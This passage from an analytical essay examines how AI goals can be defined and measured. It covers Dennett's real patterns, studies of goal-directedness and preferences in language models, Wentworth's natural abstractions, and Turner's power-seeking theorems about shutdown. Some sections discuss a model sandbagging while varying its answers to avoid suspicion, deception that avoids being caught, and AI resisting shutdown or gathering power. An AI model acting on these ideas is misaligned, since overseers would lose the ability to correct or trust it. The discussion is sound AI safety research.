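They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. Two systems can have the same goal and implement it in completely different ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as with an astronaut heading for Venus who knows it only as the Evening Star. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second set of classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second set did no better than chance.

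That experiment is weak evidence because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and the result may show only that raw weights are a bad place to look. Researchers usually examine a network's activity while it runs, as in causal abstraction.

Rajcic and Søgaard instead propose putting AI agents into realistic simulated worlds with other agents and observing whether their behaviour persists, respects norms and changes under different constraints. Nobody would have to say what the agents want. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that people may later use AI in ways that the simulations didn't anticipate. Observers would also still have to decide which outcomes count as the same. For example, if an AI loses its steel supplier and finds another, it has persisted in getting steel but not in buying from the first supplier.

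### Real patterns

Dennett agreed that goals are visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance, but he thought they were no less real for that. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) quotes him as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that one can discern only by using a certain predictive strategy. Whether that strategy works does not depend on an observer's choice to use it.

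In a 1991 essay, Dennett called such regularities "real patterns". On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Suppose we watch the mouse 1,000 times and know where the cheese was each time. Listing its moves takes 1,000 bits. If it always goes to the cheese, one short rule replaces the list. If it does so 80 percent of the time, we need the rule and a list of exceptions, which takes about 722 bits. The saving of 278 bits is MacDermott and colleagues' score of 0.19, converted from natural logarithms into bits and multiplied by 1,000.

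This test excludes the pointless goals that the formal theorems allow. We could say that Shah's twitching robot wants to follow its random pattern of ten twitches, but specifying that goal takes ten bits, as many as it saves in describing the twitches. The trivial readings in McGregor and colleagues' framework also fail because they have to list everything the system does. The choice of language can change these description lengths by only a fixed amount, so it could matter for ten twitches but not for a million moves.

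The test also changes how to interpret the table of mice. Someone who records only where the mouse ends up can't find the cheese-seeking pattern because they are missing data. Once they learn where the cheese was, they can check the pattern.

A realist can also accept the word "frame" and deny that it implies arbitrariness, as Robertson and Prunkl did for entropy. Velocity is relative to a frame too. Suppose a car doing 100 km/h is behind a lorry doing 60. From a train travelling alongside at 80, the car moves forwards at 20 and the lorry backwards at 20. Observers on the road and on the train both find that the gap is closing at 40 km/h, and in every frame the car hits the lorry if nobody brakes.

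Something similar may hold for agents. One auditor might draw the boundary of an AI around its software, and another might include the people it has hired. They would attribute different actions to the AI, but they should agree about who ends up with the world's steel. The comparison is incomplete, though, because physicists have a general rule for converting velocities between frames, and nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of a frame to future work.

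Real patterns can also overlap. If an AI has a spotless record, "it never lies" and "it never does anything that would get it caught lying" may compress the record equally well. Shah raised a related objection in the comments on jbkjr's essay. Arguments about AI risk rely on predicting what a system will do in situations unlike any it has been in, and the fact that a set of goals predicted its past behaviour doesn't show that they will predict its behaviour there. jbkjr replied that a good intentional model should work in new situations too, but Shah and jbkjr agreed that expecting this of a particular model requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

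Realists therefore have reason to intervene in a system as well as watch it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. An experimenter could move the mouse's cheese halfway through a run, and could again test the AI with a ledger that it can easily alter.

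### Measuring goals in language models

Researchers who have tried to measure goals in language models have had to decide first which outcomes to count.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put the outcome in the prompt. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy measurements of their heights. The score is the share of its abilities that the model puts to use:

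(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

For example, a model scores two-thirds if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and its skill at measuring would allow 18 cm. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below the maximum. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that had learned to be brief in training could build poor towers while pursuing brevity very effectively.

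Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, fixed a goal square on a grid and asked one of OpenAI's open models to move to it. They also trained probes to decode the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one, so many of the mistakes may have come from an imprecise representation rather than the lack of a goal. The evidence that the model uses this representation is incomplete, because overwriting single layers at the points where the researchers had decoded it did not change the moves.

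In another test, Arghal and colleagues left a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. They treat the key as a distraction because of the goal they chose. An observer who counted having the key as one of the possible outcomes could say that the model wanted it a little.

#### The "Hot Mess" study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into the square of its bias (how far its average answer is from the target) and its variance (how much its answers differ from one another). They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. They fixed the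 targets in advance: the right answer to a multiple-choice question, code that passes every test, or the lowest point of a mathematical function. They note that bias is defined only relative to a target.

Error-incoherence also depends on how outcomes are grouped. Suppose a model always gets a four-option question wrong and picks each of the three wrong answers equally often. With squared error, one of the measures in the study, its squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is one-third. If we record only "right" or "wrong", the result is "wrong" every time, and its error-incoherence is zero. A model that failed on purpose, and varied its wrong answers to avoid suspicion, would therefore look partly incoherent if we recorded which answer it chose, but perfectly consistent if we recorded only whether it was right.

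Across the tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

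A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition because it always does the same thing. A model that almost never erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, and it could still pursue a goal that people didn't want. One of the study's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised study uses the term "error-incoherence". The critic accepted that the study could have honestly reported its result about longer tasks. That result concerns reliability, though, and a system can be unreliable at the tasks people give it and still have goals of its own.

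#### Asking models what they prefer

Other researchers ask models to choose between outcomes. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs from a list of 510 outcomes and found that their choices fitted a utility function, more closely in larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used seven versions of 100 of these outcomes, from the least to the most desirable. A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41 percent of cases; with reasoning, it did so in 59 percent. A smaller GPT-5.4 model did better, at 54 percent without reasoning and 74 percent with it. The test is strict, since a single drop from 50 to 48 percent between a worse version and a better one counts as a failure.

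Distinguishing outcomes more finely had the opposite effect for Maurice, the reluctant mountaineer, whose circular preferences became consistent once he distinguished two ways of staying home. The cases differ because Maurice could rank his new outcomes however he liked, while Ajayi and colleagues fixed in advance which versions were better. They used one AI model to write the versions, and another model and human reviewers to check them.

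In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of flights, apartments and hotels and asked for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay. The judgements also contained large inconsistencies, but they concerned somebody else's preferences, so they show little about the models' own.

The experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) comes closest to testing preferences about future states, because the outcomes on offer would come about only after the work was finished. Zhou and Ackerman fixed four lists of outcomes. Three concerned saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, or animals of various species, and the fourth contained government policies. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and utility functions fitted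 to their choices predicted 94 percent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time. The models could therefore have done better work, but didn't for the outcomes they had ranked highly.

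The models did respond to harmful causes. When winning would fund something harmful, their essays beat essays written with no cause attached only 40.5 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. The quality of an essay would be the same whether a model wrote a worse one because it wanted the harm not to happen, which is a preference about the future, or because it didn't want to take part, which is a preference about its own conduct.

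## Whether different minds settle on the same macrostates

The choice of coarse-graining would matter less if every capable mind made the same one. Physics allows both Ana's records of the cards and Ben's, but if anyone who studied the cards for long enough would end up with Ana's, the auditors would stop disagreeing. An AI and the people checking it could likewise mean the same thing by "the state of the world in 2050". But if minds with different senses or goals group microstates differently, two careful auditors might never agree on which AI systems to classify as dangerous.

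John Wentworth, who co-authored the theorem about agents that stay put, thinks capable minds mostly settle on the same macrostates, which he calls *natural abstractions*. His plan for making AI safe depends on them, because he wants to search an AI's internal concepts for one that describes a good goal and direct the AI's planning toward it.

### A gas in a box

Wentworth's main example, which he restates in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a closed box. Each time two molecules collide, any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities grows. If the error grows about a hundredfold per collision, an observer who starts out knowing every velocity to thirty decimal places has no correct decimal places left after fifteen collisions. A molecule of air collides that many times in a few billionths of a second. But the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size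 of the box. Wentworth argues that after a short time, these three numbers are all that anyone can use to predict the gas, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. He calls the argument "territory-first" because it is almost entirely about the gas rather than the minds observing it.

If the laws are deterministic, the exact microstate still fixes everything the gas will do, so a being with perfect knowledge could ignore the three numbers. But greater intelligence doesn't bring anyone close to perfect knowledge. Measuring the velocities a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one or two collisions.

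This is a strong argument about gases, although even for gases the list of numbers can vary. Someone who can separate Jaynes's two kinds of argon would replace "the number of molecules" with two numbers, one for each kind.

### Variables that translate between models

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of the idea. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes directly, such as a coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

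- Mediation: once you know the latent, the parts of the data are independent, so one part no longer helps you predict another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from any one part alone.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, the details of one region barely help you predict the details of another.

Suppose that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then flips it another 1,000 times. She doesn't know its bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Here is how four variables fare:

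| Variable | Does it make the two batches independent? | Can Carol recover it from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Very nearly |
| The full list of results in the first batch | Yes | Only from the first batch |
| Whether most flips in the first batch were heads | No | Nearly always |
| The result of the very first flip | No | Only from the first batch |

Only the bias comes close to meeting both conditions.

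The theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the data but explain it with different latents. Each latent makes the two batches of data independent once it is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it, whatever Bob's is. Anything that both batches reveal is information they share, and Bob's latent has to contain all of that information, since otherwise the batches would still help to predict each other once his latent is known. Bob might track the factory that made the coin or the shape of its rim, but as long as his latent explains all the connections between the batches, someone could work out the coin's bias from it.

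Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the full list of results from either the first batch or the second as his latent, because either list makes the batches independent. So for Alice to be sure that her latent is recoverable from his, it must be recoverable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, their latents contain the same information.

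The result allows for small errors. The majorities in Carol's two batches of flips differ less than 2 percent of the time, so the second batch usually shows whether most flips in the first were heads. On average, the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

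This would help de Blanc's agent, which had to reinterpret its goal when it replaced its model of the world. If the goal concerned a natural latent, and the new model made the same predictions and explained the same connections, the agent could recover the old concept from the new one.

#### What Alice and Bob already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data and divide it into parts in the same way. They may disagree about everything else. An AI and its auditors could easily make the same predictions about coin flips, but a superintelligence would probably disagree with its auditors about what an unfamiliar plan would do to the world by 2050.

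Even a slight difference between two agents' predictions can give them different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the channel copies the message perfectly, but allows about a one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰) chance that it outputs unrelated noise. The other is almost sure that it outputs noise, and allows the same tiny chance that it copies the message. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is small for a million-bit message. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second has nothing to summarise.

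Some commenters thought this was how it should be, since the two agents believe they live in very different worlds. Their disagreement also wouldn't last if they could watch the channel. Each correct bit doubles the odds that the channel copies, so after fifty correct bits the second agent would consider copying and noise equally likely. An AI and its auditors may not be able to run an equivalent test before they must decide about a plan.

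A natural latent also may not exist. Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but nothing about a son's height follows with certainty from his father's, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. The redundancy condition is especially hard to meet for ordinary objects. One atom of a dog could also belong to an elephant, so a part of the animal identifies it as a dog only if the part is large or contains DNA. Wentworth and Lorell have been looking for a weaker condition, perhaps that most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms are enough to identify the animal.

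Latents can also be partly random, which makes them easier to find but weakens the guarantee they give. The online version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that whenever a partly random latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but later withdrew it because of "a fatal flaw".

### The observer's senses and goals

Martín Soto, another AI safety researcher, challenged the gas example in a conversation with Wentworth. Soto thought that if you cared only about where one particular molecule will be, pressure would be useless to you, because at any given pressure the molecule could be anywhere in the box. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary, because no other measurement you could realistically make now would improve your forecast of where the molecule will be later. If even those three don't help you predict what you care about,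 such as the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, you have no use for any summary.

Soto answered that this assumes a particular set of measurements. An observer's senses determine which distinctions it can draw, and the natural abstractions are the best summaries of those distinctions. An observer with different senses would draw different distinctions and might need different summaries. Wentworth agreed.

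Soto still expected capable agents to end up with much the same concepts. He compared them to players of a game who don't learn how to win until late on. Until then, it makes sense for them to collect resources and information and build tools that would help with almost any goal, which requires a wide range of concepts. Agents can also extend their senses, as people have done by building cameras that detect infrared light. Soto found it reasonable to expect that agents who keep doing this will become more alike, but he wanted quantitative arguments for it. One commenter was more doubtful, because any real agent has limited time and so learns only the small share of the available concepts that serve its purposes. Many of those make sense only to someone who has already mastered many simpler concepts that build on one another.

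Another commenter thought that the world constrains which abstractions observers form, even though macrostates depend on what an observer can perceive. In the commenter's view, people sometimes wrongly infer from this dependence that the world permits every abstraction equally. Dennett's example of a bad abstraction is the point that has half of the American population on either side of it. Almost nobody needs that concept, which is much like the centre of mass that Robertson rejects because it has no autonomous dynamics. By contrast, nearly anything that tried to model a gas would arrive at pressure.

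Soto replied that a concept is useful only for predicting or controlling something else, so someone still has to decide what else counts. We can't avoid this decision by choosing the concept that helps with the most other things, because for any grouping of microstates, however strange, we can construct just as many others that depend on it. This argument holds if every mathematically possible grouping counts, but physical sensors can't register most of them. Among those they can register, pressure probably helps us predict or control more things than the centre of the American population does. The physical world therefore constrains which concepts are useful, but only for observers who have roughly the same means of exploring it.

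#### Does the gas need an observer?

Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, argued more broadly against convergence in a February 2026 essay. Stakenborg accepts the theorem about natural latents but disputes the further claim that reality is full of them and that any sufficiently intelligent mind will find them. Stakenborg argues that even in the example of the gas, an observer has to make choices.

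One of these choices is the size of the small boxes, like Gibbs's, into which physicists divide the possible microstates before counting them. But for a given gas, making all the boxes smaller adds the same constant to the entropy of every macrostate. It doesn't change Wentworth's three numbers (the energy, the number of molecules and the volume), so this objection applies more to entropy than to them.

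Stakenborg also objects that the usual explanation of rising entropy assumes a low-entropy beginning. This objection applies to the gas, because a few of its possible microstates would send every molecule into one corner an hour from now. Anyone who forecasts from the three numbers assumes that the gas isn't in one of those microstates. But that assumption is as safe for an alien as for a human, because it depends on how our universe began.

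A third argument starts from the fact that light and gas can both have a temperature, although they are made of very different things. Stakenborg takes this as a sign that temperature is just a convenient summary. The example can also support Wentworth, because the right list of variables depends on the system but is the same for every observer. The walls of a hot oven constantly emit and absorb light, so the number of photons isn't conserved, and energy and volume are enough to summarise the light inside.

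The essay is more persuasive about the world outside the box. Physicists' theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. For example, treating light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes at the bottom of a cup, while treating it as waves gives a sensible answer only after special approximations. Stakenborg thinks an AI trained only on data about galaxies might organise the world around concepts with no obvious counterpart in photographs of dogs and chairs. Paperclips and lies are much more like dogs and chairs than like the total energy of a gas, and nobody has an argument from colliding molecules that all minds must have concepts of paperclips and lies.

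### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can test for convergence directly by comparing neural networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when trained on different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that minds tend to develop the same concepts.

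A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. Two networks' lists usually have different lengths, and their entries don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For instance, if a vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse close to one of a harbour, and a language model places the photographs' captions close together, the models agree about that pair. They found that more capable language models agreed more with vision models.

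Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 images and their accompanying texts and 204 pairs of models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models from five families, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which larger models could seem more alike by chance:

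- Larger models produce longer lists of numbers. With many more numbers than images, some common measures find similarity even between lists of random noise.
- Larger models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that is the best of 768 comparisons.

To correct for both, they shuffled the texts so that each image had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis many times. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that the shuffled data exceeded about 5 percent of the time:

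corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold.

The correction affected the measures very differently. The table shows the correlation between each score and the language model's ability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| What the measure compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
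| The overall pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The overall shape of the two sets of points (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Which ten inputs are closest to each input (mutual nearest neighbours) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour measure needed less correction, because two unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of their neighbours by chance. More capable models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but the distances between neighbours and the overall arrangement differ from model to model. The same pattern appeared for video, but only with the two larger video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

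Two minds can agree about which states are neighbours and still group them into different macrostates, just as two people can agree that turquoise lies between blue and green but disagree about whether a turquoise car is blue. Grouping states requires boundaries, and these measures don't show where a network's boundaries lie, or whether it has any.

They also don't reveal what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about mental representation, to this research. If a frog's brain responds in the same way to flies and to small pellets, the response could mean "fly" or "fly or pellet". Observing that the response occurs with both doesn't settle which it means, and neither does finding the same pattern in a second frog. Similarly, two AI systems' representations could match perfectly even if one had the concept "lie"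 and the other had "lie that somebody discovers".

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar representations could still disagree in their reasoning. Hard problems made the models' attention more diffuse, which made their representations more alike, so some of the convergence was a by-product of difficulty. The shared representations also contained task-relevant information that the models didn't use. Most of the evidence on convergence also comes from fixed images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined whether networks converge when they learn to predict the results of actions. An AI makes such predictions when it compares plans for 2050.

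#### Shared training data

Even perfect agreement among these networks would be limited evidence about minds in general, because people supplied nearly all the data the networks learned from. Gröger and colleagues' images and texts came from Wikipedia, where people had chosen what to show and how to describe it. Vision models learn from photographs of what people thought worth photographing, taken with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. Stakenborg concludes that the networks may be converging on the human-scale world as people record it. He argues that even training on everything, from medical scans to satellite pictures, would not remove this bias, because people also designed the instruments and decided where to point them.

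The data can't be the whole explanation. One of the essay's readers described training the same kind of network on two collections of text. When the collection was small enough to memorise, the network reached 97 percent accuracy in training, but nothing it had learned transferred to new material. The network trained on a collection too large to memorise reached only 42.75 percent, but it formed concepts that also fitted novels it had never seen. How much a network has to compress its data therefore seems to affect which concepts it forms, and an alien would face the same pressure to compress its own data. A better test of Wentworth's claim would compare systems that learned about the same events through very different senses, without people choosing what either of them observed.

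### Agreeing on what predicts and on what matters

Even if a test like that showed that all capable minds predict the world with the same variables, their preferences might still be about different things.

For example, in a longer version of the card game, an agent answers 1,000 questions and has the same chance of lying each time. The auditors consider every value of this chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so the agent's answers behave like the flips of Carol's coin. The chance of lying is then very nearly a natural latent over the first 500 answers and the last 500, because either half gives a good estimate of it, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about one half from the other.

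The auditors now have a reason to prefer Ana's records. Her count of the face-down cards contains everything the cards reveal about the rate of lying. Ben's records do much worse, because the auditors can't tell from the last 500 answers whether the first one was a lie, or from either half alone whether the total is even or odd.

But "it never lied" is no more a natural latent than Ben's records are, because half of the answers may not clearly show whether the agent lied. If the first 500 answers are all true, the chance that the last 500 are too is 501/1,001, or about one half. A mind that kept only an estimate of how often the agent lies could barely distinguish an agent that never lies from one that lies once in a thousand answers. That difference has little predictive value, but it is the only one that matters to the honest system.

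Wentworth could answer that a capable mind would pick up the distinction as soon as it needed it. That is probably true, but then the mind's goal selected the distinction, rather than shared methods of prediction. A commenter on Soto's conversation made a similar point about final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents with different final goals may share the concepts that help with almost any plan, but each may need extra concepts to describe its own goals. The commenter doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal. But an AI that had to predict what religious Jews will buy would also learn and use that concept, without caring what anyone eats.

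Some concepts that matter most to people may also depend on the kind of mind people have. A reader of *The Plan* suggested that "love" and "humor" are natural for humans but less so for an AI, and that people's values will change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work. Even an AI that shares a human concept will also share many similar ones. Another commenter observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". An AI that understood people well would have both concepts, along with "lie" and "lie that somebody discovers", and an auditor would still have to find out which of them its preferences were based on.

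The paperclip system raises the same difficulty. Any mind in a world full of paperclips may well form the concept "paperclip", since a few of them show what the rest are like. But an AI with that concept could want as many paperclips as possible in 2050, want to bend each one itself, or want at least one to exist every day. All three preferences use the same concept, but only the first is plainly a future-state preference.

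Shared concepts would still make the auditor's work easier. If an AI's concept of a lie is a natural latent, auditors could express it in their own terms, provided that they make the same predictions as the AI about the same events and that their own models fully explain how those events are connected. They could then test whether the AI uses the concept to score its plans. If the concept isn't a natural latent, the AI may be ranking its plans by a distinction the auditors have never thought to draw.

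## Whether the predicted danger survives a change of coarse-graining

A classification that depends on a choice is still safe to rely on if every reasonable choice leads to the same result. Doctors set the threshold for a fever at slightly different temperatures, but they all agree that a patient at 41°C has one. Likewise, auditors wouldn't have to agree on what counts as a state of the world in 2050 if, under every sensible definition, an AI with preferences about such states would probably resist shutdown and gather power. But the best-known theorems behind that prediction count states, so changing what counts as one state could change what they imply.

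### Counting final states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Like the toy coherence theorem, their results concern Markov decision processes. They assume that the agent always knows the current state and acts optimally, and that the reward function gives each state a number.

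Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions made by reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose a robot can either be shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can choose to end up running a library, a farm or a mine. Its reward depends only on which of these four final states it reaches. If a reward function ranks shutdown first, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library produces one that ranks the library first. The same swap works for the farm and the mine, so every reward function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four states, 6 put shutdown first and 18 put another state first,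 so a ranking chosen at random favours staying on three times in four.

Their measure of power involves a similar count. The power of a position is roughly the most reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, one final state offers 1/2 on average, and the best of n offers n/(n + 1).

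Someone might describe the final states differently, splitting shutdown into nine states according to where the robot's arm comes to rest, or merging the library, the farm and the mine into a single state, "still running".

| Description | Final states after shutdown | Final states after staying on | Random ranking favours staying on | Power after shutdown | Power after staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
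| Original | 1 | 3 | 3 times in 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Shutdown split into nine | 9 | 3 | 3 times in 12 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Other three merged | 1 | 1 | 1 time in 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem is true in every row, but in the second row the odds favour shutdown. Even in the first row, the result has nothing to do with being switched off, because the same reasoning gives odds of three to one against the mine or any other single final state.

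Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example already has many game-over states, because the "game over" screen shows the final positions when a ghost catches the player. But dying on the next move leads to only one of these states, while surviving it keeps thousands of endings available, so most reward functions favour surviving.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the earlier assumption of optimal behaviour. It extends the results to decision-makers that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any that choose by expected utility. The theorems then apply to more realistic agents, but they still require a list of outcomes.

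### States, observations and actions

Turner later compared utility functions over three kinds of outcome: states, histories of what the agent observes, and histories that also include its actions. A scaled-down version of Turner's example has four lamps, all off at the start, and the agent flips one at each of four steps. If it begins with the first lamp, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it begins with the second lamp, it keeps control for the other three steps.

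| What the utility function ranks | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Random ranking favours surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 8 times in 9 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 64 | 64 times in 65 |
| Action–observation histories | 64 | 64 | 1 time in 2 |

The surviving agent can choose among 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of flips. These lead to only eight final arrangements, because four flips always leave an even number of lamps on. The dead agent can still press switches in 64 different sequences. A utility function that ranks the agent's actions distinguishes all 64, even though the lamps don't respond.

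This comparison resolves a disagreement in the comments on Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A commenter cited Turner as having found that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. That is true if a trajectory includes only what the agent observes. Byrnes replied that he meant trajectories in the broadest sense, in which even "don't turn left at this moment" is a preference over trajectories. Trajectories in that sense also include what the agent does, and a random preference over them produces no tendency to seek power.

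Turner concluded that the incentive to seek power comes from caring about observations or world states, which supports Byrnes's distinction. But Turner also noted that the distinction disappears if each observation includes the agent's previous action. Reversible physics has a similar effect if the agent can see the entire state of the world, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. So at the level of microstates, the count gives no reason to expect power-seeking from a random preference about the future. Turner added that reversibility alone doesn't remove the incentive if the agent can't see everything.

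In 2023 Turner added a warning to the essay, saying that its narrow claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". Reward functions in training mostly adjust an AI's behaviour, and the AI need not adopt them as goals. In another discussion, Turner suggested that the theorems are more informative about utility functions inside an agent, defined over the concepts it plans with. If so, the states to count are the ones defined by those concepts, and auditors can't count them until they know what the concepts are.

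### The philosophers' objections

Thorstad changes the environment instead of the description. In his Dreamland Problem, an agent can enter one of two small rooms or go to Dreamland, a large network of states that replaces the single shutdown state. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

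Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the prediction, engineers could easily remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The dilemma works against an argument that only counts states, but the rooms in Thorstad's example offer very little. An AI that stays on in the real world can usually count sheep too, so it has most of what Dreamland offers and much more. Defenders can therefore treat every sheep-counting state as different and still predict that most goals favour staying on. This reply would fail if Dreamland came with far more computing power than the AI could obtain outside.

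Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, no matter how many reassignments of those numbers would have made it resist. The reassignments matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions and that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others. They worry that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

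An agent could also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent may want to be in the best position to achieve its goals even when those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow instead asked what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or offer more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results at best weakly support the forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad cites Gallow's further point that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

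### Which groupings a defender can rule out

The agent's abilities can give a reason to reject the nine-way split of shutdown that doesn't depend on the split's effect on the result. Suppose the robot's arm drops at random into one of nine positions when the power goes off. The robot can't choose among the nine final states, so shutdown is a lottery over them. If rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1, the lottery is worth the average of nine rewards, which is usually close to 1/2. The robot compares that average with the best of the three other states, and prefers to stay on about 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when shutdown was a single state. This is an example of the bias against leaving things to chance that Gallow describes.

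If the robot can choose where its arm will rest before it shuts down, it can presumably choose where to put its arm in the library, the farm and the mine too. A description that counted arm positions in both cases would have 9 final states after shutdown and 27 after staying on, so the robot would again be on in three in four final states. The figure is 3 in 12 only if the describer distinguishes between arm positions after shutdown but ignores them when the robot stays on.

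The same consideration limits the danger from goals about exact microstates. Suppose each of the four original states covers a million microstates, each with its own random reward, and the robot can't control which of them occurs. The million rewards average out, so the four options typically differ in value by less than a thousandth. Staying on is still the best choice three times in four, but the robot gains almost nothing by it, and even a tiny disadvantage to resisting shutdown would probably outweigh the benefit. Real macrostates cover vastly more than a million microstates. Defenders can therefore set aside most goals about microstates because no agent could do much about them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rewritten "never lie", which an agent can satisfy just by being honest.

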